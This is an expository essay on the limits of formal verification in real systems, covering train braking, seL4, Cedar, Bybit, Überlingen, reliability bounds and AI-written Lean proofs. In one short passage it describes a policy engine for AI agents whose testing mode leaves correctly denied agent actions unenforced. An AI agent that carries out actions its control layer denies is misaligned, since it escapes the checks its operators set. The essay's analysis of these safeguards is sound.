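Models of physical systems are harder to get right, since nobody can write down everything that affects a moving train. Suppose engineers prove that a train always stops before a red signal, using a model in which the brakes reduce its speed by at least 1 meter per second every second. A train moving at v meters per second then needs at most v²/2 meters to stop, so at 20 meters per second (72 km/h), the controller has to brake by the time 200 meters remain.

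If wet rails reduce the braking rate to 0.8 meters per second squared, the train needs 250 meters to stop. It passes the signal at about 9 meters per second, although the controller behaved exactly as proved. Sensors and actuators can cause similar failures. If the brakes take a second longer to engage than in the model, the train travels another 20 meters first. If the train calculates its position by counting wheel turns, it will underestimate how far it has gone when the wheels slide.

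Engineers can choose a more cautious model, such as a braking rate of 0.5 to allow for very slippery rails. Trains would then have to start braking 400 meters from the signal, so fewer of them could use the line.

### Paris Métro line 14

The proved controller with the best service record is probably the one on the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in October 1998 after a project called Météor. Matra Transport International developed the line's safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers write an abstract specification and turn it into code in several steps, proving at each step that the new version still meets the previous one. A translator then produced code in Ada, a programming language common in safety-critical systems.

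Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the B method, gave the project's figures in *Formal Methods in Industry* (2006). The engineers wrote 115,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. They had to prove 27,800 statements. Software proved about 92% of these automatically, and people spent about seven person-months proving the rest.

In *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (2007), Lecomte, Servat and Pouzancre reported that nobody had found a bug in this software after the proof, either in testing or in almost nine years of service. The software was still at version 1.0. All three authors worked for ClearSy, which develops the main tool for the B method, so they had an interest in its success. But a serious fault on a busy public railway would have been hard to hide.

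In addition to the proof, the software was protected by running on a coded processor, which detects hardware faults by adding redundancy to each number. In a simplified version, the computer stores every number as a multiple of 97, so 5 becomes 485 and 8 becomes 776. Their sum is 1,261, which is 13 × 97. If a fault flips one bit and changes this to 1,260, the result is no longer a multiple of 97 and the check fails. The real code uses a much larger constant and also detects a valid number that is out of date or belongs to another variable. It can catch many compiler errors too.

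If the check fails, the equipment withdraws the train's permission to move and the train brakes. This works because a stopped train is usually safe. Line 14's good record is therefore due to the proved software, the coded processor and the brakes together, and it can't show how much each contributed.

### Ariane 5's first flight

A rocket in flight cannot stop when something goes wrong. On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions traced the failure to software reused from Ariane 4. The accident shows what can happen when a component is used outside the conditions it was built for, though it does not show a proof failing, because nobody had formally verified this software.

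The software ran in the unit that measured the rocket's motion. It converted a 64-bit floating-point number, which depended on horizontal velocity, to a 16-bit integer with a maximum of 32,767. The engineers had identified seven such conversions that could overflow. To save processor time, they protected only four. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they believed the values could not get too large. That was true for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the number exceeded the limit.

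The processor detected the overflow and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had already failed in the same way. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and turned the engine nozzles sharply, which put the rocket under more force than it could withstand. The calculation that overflowed was not needed after lift-off, but it kept running because of a requirement from Ariane 4.

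A contract for the conversion would have contained this precondition:

> The value is between −32,768 and 32,767.

To reuse the component with a proof, engineers would have had to show that every Ariane 5 flight met this condition, which they could not have done with the correct trajectory. Jézéquel and Meyer made a similar argument in *Put It in the Contract* (1997). The engineer Ken Garlington, in a published critique, doubted that a contract would have prevented the accident in practice. His objection has some force, because the inquiry found that the unit's requirements did not include Ariane 5's trajectory. If the engineers had checked the condition against Ariane 4's trajectory, the proof would have succeeded and the rocket would still have failed.

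A run-time test would not have been enough either, since the processor detected the overflow. The designers had expected random hardware faults, for which it makes sense to shut down one unit and switch to another. That response could not help when both units had the same mistake.

### Checking the model in operation

Engineers can also test a model's assumptions while the system runs. ModelPlex, a method that Mitsch and Platzer introduced in 2014, derives these tests from a verified model of a controller and its physical surroundings. Each test is a formula that compares the latest measurements with the previous ones. A proof shows that if the formula is true, the model permits the change between them. If the test passes at every step, and the measurements are accurate, the safety theorem applies to the system's behavior so far.

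In the train example, a monitor could check once a second that braking has reduced the speed by at least 1 meter per second. On the wet rails, the speed drops from 20 to 19.2 meters per second in the first second, so the first check fails. About 180 meters remain, and the train now needs a braking rate of just over 1.02 meters per second squared. An emergency brake that presses on the rail might provide this. If every brake depends on the grip of the wheels, the train cannot stop in time even though the monitor has detected the problem.

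ModelPlex therefore includes a test of whether the system would stay safe until the next measurement even if reality differed from the model by up to a chosen amount. If the engineers allow for brakes that are 20% weaker, the train starts to brake 250 meters from the signal and stops in time. Another test checks each command before it takes effect, so an unverified controller can drive the train, with a verified one taking over if a command fails.

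All these tests depend on the sensors. If the wheels lock and slide, a sensor on the axle reports that the speed has fallen from 20 m/s (72 km/h) to 0, so the test for weak brakes passes while the train is still moving fast. The monitor could detect this if the model also contained an upper limit on braking, because no train can stop from that speed in one second.

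## Does the guarantee survive configuration and human operators?

Even if the processor and the brakes behave as the models predict, people can still defeat a verified component through how they set it up or what they tell it to do, without any bug in its code. An engineer can turn on a feature that the proof doesn't cover, an administrator can give the component the wrong rules, or an attacker can trick an operator into sending a harmful command that the component correctly accepts.

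### Which seL4 has the proofs?

seL4 is really a family of kernels. Engineers choose a processor and a set of features, and the build system compiles a different kernel for each choice. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that someone who has downloaded seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel.

The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later milestones from Proofcraft (2026), a company that extends the proofs.

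| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Since August 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time scheduling | Since June 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |
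| 64-bit Intel-type, without virtual machines | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| Several cores sharing one kernel | No | No | No |

None of the verified configurations covers the kernel's control of an IOMMU, so engineers who use an IOMMU to restrict a network card rely on unverified code.

Small differences between products can determine whether seL4's proofs apply. The HiFive Unleashed and the PolarFire Icicle Kit have the same types of RISC-V core, but the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms* lists a proof configuration only for the HiFive. Coverage has improved quickly, though. According to the Foundation, the proofs applied to 18 of 32 configurations in 2024, and by November 2025 every supported Arm platform had a verified configuration (*seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release*, 2025).

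One seL4 build option, on by default, blocks settings that would undermine the proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Configurations* warns that a kernel built with this option is not necessarily verified.

### Turning on a second core

Suppose a product runs on 64-bit Arm with all three proofs, and an engineer turns on multicore support because the product is too slow. None of the three proofs applies any longer. They assume that nothing interrupts the steps of a kernel call, but with several cores, another core can act between any two steps. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) adds a footnote to the claim that seL4 is the world's most highly assured kernel: "only when running on a single core".

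In July 2026, the developers fixed a bug that a proof about one core would not cover, because the bug occurs only when two cores interact. On Intel-type processors, one core can make another stop and wait. If this happened just as a program on the second core was entering the kernel, the kernel corrupted the address at which that program should resume.

Confidentiality is harder to recover than the other properties. The theorem applies to groups of programs that take turns in fixed time slots, and seL4 does not support this kind of scheduling on several cores.

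The product may still work well, since most of its code is unchanged and many people have tested it. But the engineer now has ordinary evidence for the kernel instead of a proof. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes a bug that crashed the whole system when Arm products combined multicore with virtual machines. The notes call this combination "not thoroughly tested" but say people generally assume it works.

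Virtual machines on Intel-type processors have had worse problems. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it could together make the kernel jump to an address they chose and run their own code with full control of the computer. The flaw was present in three earlier releases. The helicopter team used virtual machines to contain Linux, so an engineer who copied their design on an Intel-type processor would have depended on the least protected part of the kernel.

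The developers of seL4 report no functional correctness defects in verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. They have an interest in that record, and unverified features such as multicore are also harder to write. But the security notices in these releases fit the claim, tracing every flaw to unverified configurations or to something the proofs assume. Some of those assumptions affect verified configurations. The July 2026 release also fixed a crash on 32-bit Arm that a program could cause by having the kernel clean the cache for memory no longer in use. The proof did not rule this out because it assumes that cache operations work. A later release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of such code, and the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits Anthropic with reporting several of the problems.

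A safer way to use several cores is to run a separate copy of seL4 on each one. Each copy works much like the single-core kernel in the existing proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules verification of this design to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

Some conditions are so inconvenient that engineers may give up the property rather than meet them. Until 2026, the confidentiality proof required a fixed schedule of time slots. A virtual machine needs long slots to start up but short ones afterwards to respond quickly. Proofcraft added a way to switch between prepared schedules and extended the proof to cover it, so engineers can now use a different schedule for each phase.

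### A correct engine with the wrong rules

Cedar is Amazon's language for access rules, together with an engine that applies them. An application queries the engine to check whether a user may perform an action. The engine allows the action if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does.

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the proofs cover a model of the engine written in Lean. One proof, for example, shows that a request is always denied if a forbid rule matches it. The engine that customers use is a separate program in Rust, which the developers compare with the model on millions of random inputs. They found four bugs while writing the proofs and 21 through testing. Testing missed others. At one point the Rust code mishandled the `in` operation, which decides whether a user belongs to a group, and the random inputs never exposed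 the mistake.

Even a full proof of the Rust code would not cover the rules a customer writes. The theorem has to hold for every possible set of rules, so it can only establish that the engine's decision follows from the rules it is given. If a company's rules let interns read everyone's salary, a correct engine will allow it. The engine also relies on the application to supply facts such as who is an intern.

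Suppose an administrator writes a Cedar rule that forbids access to a file when `resource.private` is true, but misspells it as `resource.pivate`. The file has no such attribute, so the rule causes an error and Cedar ignores it. This leaves private files unprotected without anyone noticing, whereas a similar mistake in a permit rule would be noticed because it would lock people out. Cedar's validator catches the misspelling by comparing the rule with a list of the application's data types. Disselkoen and colleagues proved that a rule which passes the validator never causes a type error, as long as the requests match that list too.

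The validator can't catch a mistake in a rule that is still valid. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing application whose original rule lets people view their own photos and any photo that is not private. A programmer splits it into three simpler rules: owners may view their photos, anyone may view photos, and nobody, including the owner, may view private photos.

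| Request | Original rule | Three new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Alice views her public photo | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bob views Alice's public photo | Allowed | Allowed |
| Bob views Alice's private photo | Denied | Denied |
| Alice views her private photo | Allowed | Denied |

The new forbid rule overrides Alice's right to see her own photo. Cedar's analysis tool finds this by translating the old and new sets of rules into formulas and using a solver to search for a request that one set allows and the other denies. If the solver proves that no such request exists, the sets are equivalent. Here the tool reports that the new rules allow less. The programmer can fix them by removing the forbid rule and adding "unless the file is private" to the rule about images.

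The method is fast enough for everyday use. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) reports that translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average in its experiments. AWS has proved that the translation is correct and says that the results therefore match what happens in production. That match still depends on the tests that connect the model to the Rust engine.

Comparing two sets of rules helps only if one of them is right. If the original rule exposed private photos, an equivalent replacement would expose them too. The tool can also find rules that never apply or that block everything, but it can't determine who should see a photo unless someone specifies that separately. *AutoCedar* (2026) presents a system that turns requirements people have written in English into an explicit record of what they intend, then has a language model write rules until Cedar's tools find no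 conflict with the record. These checks would not catch an error in the record itself.

Verified configuration generators such as CAmkES have the same limit, because the engineer's description may itself connect the wrong components.

Administrators can also leave correct rules unenforced. Amazon's service that uses Cedar to control what AI agents may do has a testing mode in which, according to AWS, the engine records its decisions without enforcing them. If someone forgets to change the mode after testing, the agent still carries out requests that the engine correctly denies.

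### What the Bybit signers approved

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a Safe wallet, a program on the Ethereum blockchain that carries out a transaction only after several people have signed it. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets.

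The security firms Sygnia and Verichains found that the attackers had changed the code of the website where the signers prepared transactions. The altered code acted only on particular wallets, including Bybit's. It showed the signers the transfer they expected but sent a different transaction to their signing devices.

A Safe wallet stores the address of another program that contains its rules. The transaction that Bybit's staff signed ran the attackers' code with permission to change the wallet's data, and this code replaced the stored address with the address of the attackers' program. The wallet then followed the attackers' rules, so they could empty it without any more signatures.

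The attackers did not need a bug in the wallet's program. If the program had been proved never to execute a transaction without enough valid signatures, the theorem would have remained true throughout the theft, because the signatures were valid. The assumption that people who sign a transaction know what it does was outside the theorem, and it failed.

A better display could help restore that assumption. The signing device could decode the transaction and show a plain warning that it will replace the wallet's rules. The device would have to do this itself, since attackers could have removed a warning from the compromised website. Signers could also work out the expected transaction on a separate computer and compare it with the one the device shows. Both measures depend on people paying attention to a check that almost always passes. The wallet could reduce that dependence by delaying any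 change to its rules for a day, which would give the owners time to notice and cancel it.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zürich told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on both aircraft, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated the instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

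Researchers had formally analysed the logic of TCAS before the accident. Nancy Leveson led a group that wrote a formal specification of TCAS for the US aviation regulator. In *Completeness and Consistency in Hierarchical State-Based Requirements* (1996), Heimdahl and Leveson checked whether such a specification defines a response to every situation and never gives two conflicting ones. In *Model Checking Large Software Specifications* (1998), Chan and colleagues automatically searched part of the TCAS specification for violations of chosen properties. Both teams analysed an older version of TCAS than the two aircraft carried, and neither showed that aircraft would stay apart if a crew disobeyed its instructions.

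The advice TCAS gave that night would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The German accident investigators found that the rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual treated obeying controllers as a main way to avoid collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS if a controller contradicts it. Engineers also improved the software so that TCAS is better at reversing its advice to one aircraft when the other moves the wrong way. This makes the system less dependent on both crews following its advice.

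### Is safety a property of the whole system?

Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of a whole system, including its operators, managers and regulators. In her view, reliable components are not enough to make a system safe, because accidents can come from interactions between parts that each work as designed. A system can also be safe with an unreliable part if the rest of the system keeps that part's failures from causing harm.

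Her method, STPA, begins with the accidents to be prevented and examines the commands that could lead to them. For each command, the analysts ask whether it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon. A controller's order to descend is dangerous while the same crew has a TCAS instruction to climb. The analysts would require a clear rule about which to obey, or a way to show the controller the TCAS instruction. In Bybit's case, signing is dangerous if the screen and the device hold different transactions, so the signers need a display that the website can't alter.

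These answers are easier to find after an accident. An analyst still has to think of the dangerous combinations, and no theorem guarantees that the list is complete. But the conflict at Überlingen was foreseeable, because in January 2001 two Japanese airliners had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction that contradicted TCAS.

Both disasters support Leveson's argument. Anjana Rajan makes a similar point in a keynote abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), writing that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability".

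Component proofs can still contribute meaningfully to safety. The designers of the HACMS quadcopter began with requirements for its whole mission computer, as Leveson recommends. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* lists four of these requirements, including that the camera software can't influence the flight. The designers then made every message from outside pass through one cryptography component. Because seL4 enforced that arrangement, they could largely ignore the Linux software and concentrate on the cryptography component and its connections.

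The proof was valuable because the designers had already worked out which failures would be dangerous and had positioned the verified kernel to stop them. They had also assumed that nobody would jam the radio link, and the kernel could not prevent jamming. At Überlingen, the danger came from pilots acting on the controller's radio instructions. No proof about TCAS software could have prevented that, although a system-wide analysis might have led someone to change the manual.

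## Can the assurance of the whole system be given as a number?

Regulators and customers often ask how likely a system is to fail. A proof about one component isn't enough to determine that, but we can calculate the largest share of failures it could prevent. If a share f of a system's failures starts in one component, making that component perfect removes at most f of them. For example, if the component causes 20 of every 100 failures, a flawless replacement still leaves 80.

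### What a perfect library would leave

Lazar, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Why does cryptographic software fail?*, sorted 269 vulnerabilities that a public database had labeled as cryptographic issues between January 2011 and May 2014.

| Where the mistake was | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic algorithms, such as AES | 7 | 3% |
| Protocols and other library code | 39 | 14% |
| Applications | 223 | 83% |

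Perfect cryptographic libraries would therefore have prevented at most 46 of these vulnerabilities, or 17%. Perfect versions of the basic algorithms, which are most of what HACL* provides, would have prevented at most seven. Four of those seven involved weak keys, which a proof rules out only if the specification requires the code to reject them. The applications had more basic problems: 79 cases of not encrypting the data at all, 42 of not properly checking a server's certificate, and 25 of the secret key being written into the program. In Fonseca and colleagues' sample of product bugs, perfect protocols would have removed at most about 2%.

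The ceiling depends on which bugs one counts. Without the 79 cases of missing encryption, the libraries' share rises from 17% to 24%. Lazar and colleagues left out 42 bugs that only caused denial of service, and they would have missed any library bug that the database had filed under another label, such as memory errors. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) studied vulnerabilities in eight cryptographic libraries and, according to PortSwigger's *'Complexity is an even worse enemy of security in cryptographic software'*, found that more came from memory handling than from mistakes in implementing encryption. Proving a library memory-safe could therefore prevent many bugs that Lazar's count omits.

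Counting vulnerabilities also treats them as equally harmful. One misplaced line in Apple's TLS code left millions, perhaps billions, of devices vulnerable to server impersonation for over a year. It counts as one vulnerability, as does a forgotten encryption step in an obscure application.

Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) later analyzed 936 open-source Java applications and found that 88% failed to use cryptographic interfaces securely. This is a share of applications, not of vulnerabilities, so it doesn't give a new value for f.

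### A component that limits damage elsewhere

The ceiling applies to faults inside the component. A component can do more if it also limits the harm from faults elsewhere, as seL4 did when the Red Team controlled the helicopter's camera software but could not get any further.

In *The Jury Is In*, Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) estimated how much this could help a general-purpose operating system. They took all 115 Linux vulnerabilities rated critical by late 2017 and imagined a system with the same features built on a microkernel like seL4. They asked what each flaw would let an attacker do in that system to a bug-free application that needed the network, stored files and the screen. Two of the researchers judged each flaw separately and the third settled disagreements, which let them classify 112 of the 115.

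| Effect of the new design | Vulnerabilities | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminated, even if the microkernel is unverified | 33 | 29% |
| Eliminated only if the microkernel is verified | 12 | 11% |
| Attacker can only stop one service | 19 | 17% |
| Attacker can still read or change some data | 43 | 38% |
| No improvement | 5 | 4% |

For instance, a flaw in a driver for wireless USB devices could let an attacker run code inside the Linux kernel. In the imagined system, the driver would be an ordinary program with little access to anything else. But a flaw in a touchscreen driver would remain critical, because an attacker could use the driver to replace the phone's start-up software and so gain control before the kernel started.

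Only 12 of the flaws were in work that a microkernel must do itself, so perfecting that code alone would have removed about 11% of them. Perfecting that code and isolating the other components would have made about 96% of the flaws less than critical. Most of the benefit came from the design, but the design depends on a sound kernel. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, points to critical vulnerabilities in systems based on three commercial microkernels.

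Heiser, who led seL4's development, made the estimate with two undergraduate students, according to a 2018 post on Heiser's blog, *microkernels really do improve security*. They put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, but that does not cover bias in their judgments. They also assumed that programmers would design applications to rely as little as possible on each service, and they did not count new bugs the imagined system would have. The study is good evidence that isolation helps, but the percentages are rough.

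### From a proof to a failure rate

Aircraft designers need numbers for risks that are too small to measure by testing. Suppose 100 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in total. If 100 different failures could each destroy an aircraft, and none should happen in that time, each can occur no more than about once in a billion hours. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) cites a calculation that testing software to this standard could take 114,000 years. Realistic random testing can support a claim of about one failure in 10,000 demands, but not a much stronger one.

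A long record of use is not much easier to rely on. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, explains that nearly 500,000 hours without a failure are needed for 99% confidence in a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours. The software and the way people use it must also stay the same throughout, so the count of hours has to start again after every update.

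A proof does not give a failure rate either, but Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, suggested a way to get from a proof to a failure rate. Assessors can treat a simple, verified program as "possibly perfect" and estimate the probability that it is not perfect. A perfect program never fails in a way that matters, however long it runs. This requires more than correctness, because the specification has to be right too.

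The probability of imperfection can be understood as the share of faulty programs among all those that similar teams might have written for the same task with the same methods. An imperfect program might fail only rarely, but Rushby cautiously assumes that it always fails. The probability of failure is then no greater than the probability of imperfection.

### Two ways to stop a reactor

This idea is most useful when either of two components is enough to keep a system safe. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can shut down its reactor. One has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim believably that it is perfect, and was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and much simpler.

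Suppose each system used complex software that failed once in 1,000 demands. Both would fail together once in a million demands only if their failures were independent. They may not be, because some situations are harder to handle than others, and both programs may fail in the same ones. If they always failed together, the combined rate would still be one in 1,000.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows that, for a system with a complex component A and a simple component B, the two numbers can be multiplied if one of them is a probability of imperfection.

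1. The system fails only if A and B both fail on the same demand.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability that the system fails is therefore no greater than the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect, whatever the demand. If A's failure rate is known, learning that B has a fault somewhere does not change the chance that A fails this time.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

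> P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect)

Suppose A fails once in 1,000 demands and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect. Imagine 100 power stations, each with its own version of B, and suppose one of those versions is imperfect. If every station has 1,000 demands, A fails about once at each. At 99 stations, B shuts down the reactor when A fails. At the other, we cautiously assume that B fails too. That makes about one system failure in 100,000 demands.

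A and B can still share a cause of failure, such as a faulty sensor or a misunderstood safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability, C, for these common causes, so the bound becomes approximately C plus the product. British nuclear regulators recommend never claiming that C is below 1 in 100,000. The table uses that value.

| A fails | B is imperfect | Product | Bound including C |
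|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 99,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 99,900 |

Making B a hundred times less likely to be imperfect only halves the total bound, because a better proof about B does not affect the common causes.

The bound also assumes that demands arise by chance, but an attacker can search for an input that makes A fail. If the attacker finds one, A's probability of failure is effectively 1, and the bound rises to the probability that B is imperfect. In the first example, the bound would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100.

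A second component can also create danger by acting when it shouldn't. In May 1997 the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that temporarily shut off the displays. The monitor did what its designers had specified, so a proof that it met its specification would not have helped.

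### When every part has to work

Most verified components in everyday software are in series with other parts, meaning that a failure in any of them can make the system fail. To connect securely to a website, for example, a browser needs its verified cipher, the code that calls the cipher and the code that checks certificates all to work, so the risks of the three parts add up.

Suppose a verified cipher has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, and the glue code around it has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious flaw. The chance that at least one is faulty is about 1.01%, and a perfect cipher would only reduce it to 1%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives one in a million, which is the chance that both are faulty.

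The same arithmetic applies to confidence in an argument that has several necessary steps. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of an argument that an AI system would not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. They used two formulas:

> Confidence in the conclusion ≥ 1 − the sum of the doubts about each component
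>
> If the components are independent, confidence = the product of the confidence in each

An assessor who wants 95% confidence in the conclusion can divide only 5% doubt among the seven components, or about 0.7% each. Each component therefore needs about 99.3% confidence, and the product formula gives almost the same answer. Barrett and colleagues doubt that assessors could justify 99.3% confidence in claims about uncertain future events. With less optimistic figures, including 60% for one piece of evidence, the product was 20% and the lower bound was zero.

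### Where would the probability come from?

Rushby lists three ways the verification of a program could be flawed, from most to least concerning: the formal specification or assumptions may be wrong, the proof may leave something out, or the proof tool may accept a false theorem. The bugs in CompCert and HACL* fit this order fairly well, since they came from specifications and unverified code, not from false proofs. The requirements may also be wrong, but Rushby treats that as a flaw in the safety argument for the whole system.

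For a simple backup program, Rushby suggests a total budget of 1 in 10,000, with about a tenth of it for the proof tool. Rushby then argues that assessors could justify about 1 in 10,000 for each of the other two risks. That brings the total to 2.1 in 10,000, about twice the budget, but the difference matters little for such rough estimates. In their later paper, Littlewood and Rushby used a deliberately cautious 1 in 100 because nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities.

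The probability that a verified program is imperfect is a judgment by experts, because counting past failures is unlikely to establish it. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 verified programs are imperfect, researchers would need about 30,000 comparable programs, all without a fault. The available record is tiny and includes faults. Fonseca and colleagues found a specification bug in two of the three systems they studied, although those systems were much more complex than the backups Rushby has in mind.

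Such judgments can also influence each other. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, assessors may reasonably lose confidence in B. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues continued work on this problem in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Littlewood and Rushby describe a method that avoids this problem by multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. If assessors are 95% sure that A fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% sure that B's probability of imperfection is below 1 in 10,000, they can be at least 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. Up to 15% doubt remains about the whole claim, which makes the result less impressive than it sounds.

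A more basic objection, which Böhme cites from Herley and van Oorschot, is that people commonly mistake mathematical guarantees for properties of real systems. An assessor can assign a probability to each known way that a proof might mislead, but has little basis for estimating the ones nobody has thought of. This is a good reason to distrust a figure such as 1 in 10,000 on its own. The formulas are still useful for comparing designs, for example by showing that improving the proof about B is a waste of effort when C is much larger than the product.

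### Arguing for a claim

Engineers can present the evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument for a claim about the system. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method that uses probability as one of several ways to assess confidence. The argument must also be logically sound, reviewers must search for reasons to doubt it, and someone must decide whether the remaining risks are acceptable.

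A simplified assurance case for the HACMS helicopter might start with the claim that only commands from the authorized ground station reach the flight computer. The table lists what would have to be true for this claim to hold.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Other components cannot bypass the cryptography component | seL4's proofs and checks on the access rights |
| The cryptography component rejects forged messages | Tests and review, since Ivory ensures only memory safety |
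| Nobody else has the keys | Isolation on the aircraft and procedures on the ground |

A reviewer might object that an attacker could replay a recorded command, as was possible on an early version of the quadcopter. Bloomfield and Rushby call such an objection a defeater. Until the engineers answer it, the claim about the cryptography component has no support, and neither does the main claim, however strong the proofs about seL4 are. The engineers could number the messages, make the component reject repeats, and add evidence that it does. These changes wouldn't prevent radio jamming, but jamming doesn't contradict the main claim, so the engineers would record it as a separate risk. Someone would then have to decide whether to fly despite it.

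Some assessors count defeaters, which are objections to an assurance case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 8|10 means that engineers have resolved eight of ten known defeaters. This is easy to calculate, but it is not an 80% probability, because either remaining defeater could invalidate the assurance case. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) treat logic and the search for defeaters as the main tests, and use probability to compare the cost of more evidence with the confidence it would add.

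An assurance case is only as good as the search for objections to it. People who have spent years on a system may overlook its weaknesses or want it approved, so Barrett and colleagues recommend including reviewers from outside the organization.

### Proofs and tests for aircraft software

Aviation regulators accept DO-178C, a standard that lists objectives for developers to meet, instead of asking for a probability that software is perfect. The standard sets more objectives for software whose failure would do more harm. The table combines the number of objectives at each level, from slides by Rushby (2017), with the failure rates that Rushby's 2009 paper associates with the same levels in the previous version of the standard.

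| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Associated failure rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 | 1 in a billion |
| B | 69 | 21 | 1 in 10 million |
| C | 62 | 8 | 1 in 100,000 |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but its associated failure rate is 100 times lower. One difference is a stricter test of decisions in the code. For the condition `a && b`, the tests must show that changing `a` alone can change the result, and likewise for `b`. This test is useful, but nobody can derive a factor of 100 from it. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the objectives make the software more likely to be perfect, and argue that the good record of aircraft software supports the low failure rates.

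DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, lets developers meet some objectives with formal proofs instead of reviews or tests. For example, they can prove that a function meets its detailed requirements instead of testing it on selected inputs. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs under the previous version of the standard.

Developers who want this credit must justify the proof method and all its assumptions. Testers normally measure how much of the code their tests have run, which can expose missing requirements and code that serves no purpose. A proof doesn't run the code, so developers have to look for these problems in other ways. If the proof is about source code, they also have to show that it still holds for the compiled program. They must still run some tests on the type of computer the aircraft will carry, because a proof only assumes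 that the computer behaves like its model.

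## What changes when AI writes the component and its proof?

Most of the projects so far verified only a small part of a system because proofs took years of skilled work. AI models can now write many such proofs in minutes or hours, so engineers can verify more. The models are also good at finding bugs in whatever engineers leave unverified. People have tried both on a compression library called lean-zip.

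### A compression library in Lean

zlib is a C library for compressing data, and a great many programs include it. In February 2026 Kim Morrison, who works for the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude write a version in Lean and prove theorems about it with little human guidance. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, described the work in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Claude first wrote a simple, readable version and ran zlib's existing tests on it. The proofs came next, and then work began on a faster version. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) counts about 660 sessions with Claude and 653 accepted changes in two months.

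In words, the main theorem is:

> For every string of bytes shorter than 1 GiB, and at every compression level, decompressing the compressed string returns the original string.

No set of tests could establish this, but the theorem covers only data that lean-zip's own compressor produced, so it doesn't restrict what the decompressor does with a file from an attacker. It doesn't require any compression either, since two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. Evidence that lean-zip uses the real zlib format has to come from elsewhere, such as zlib's tests. The theorem also sets no limit on time or memory.

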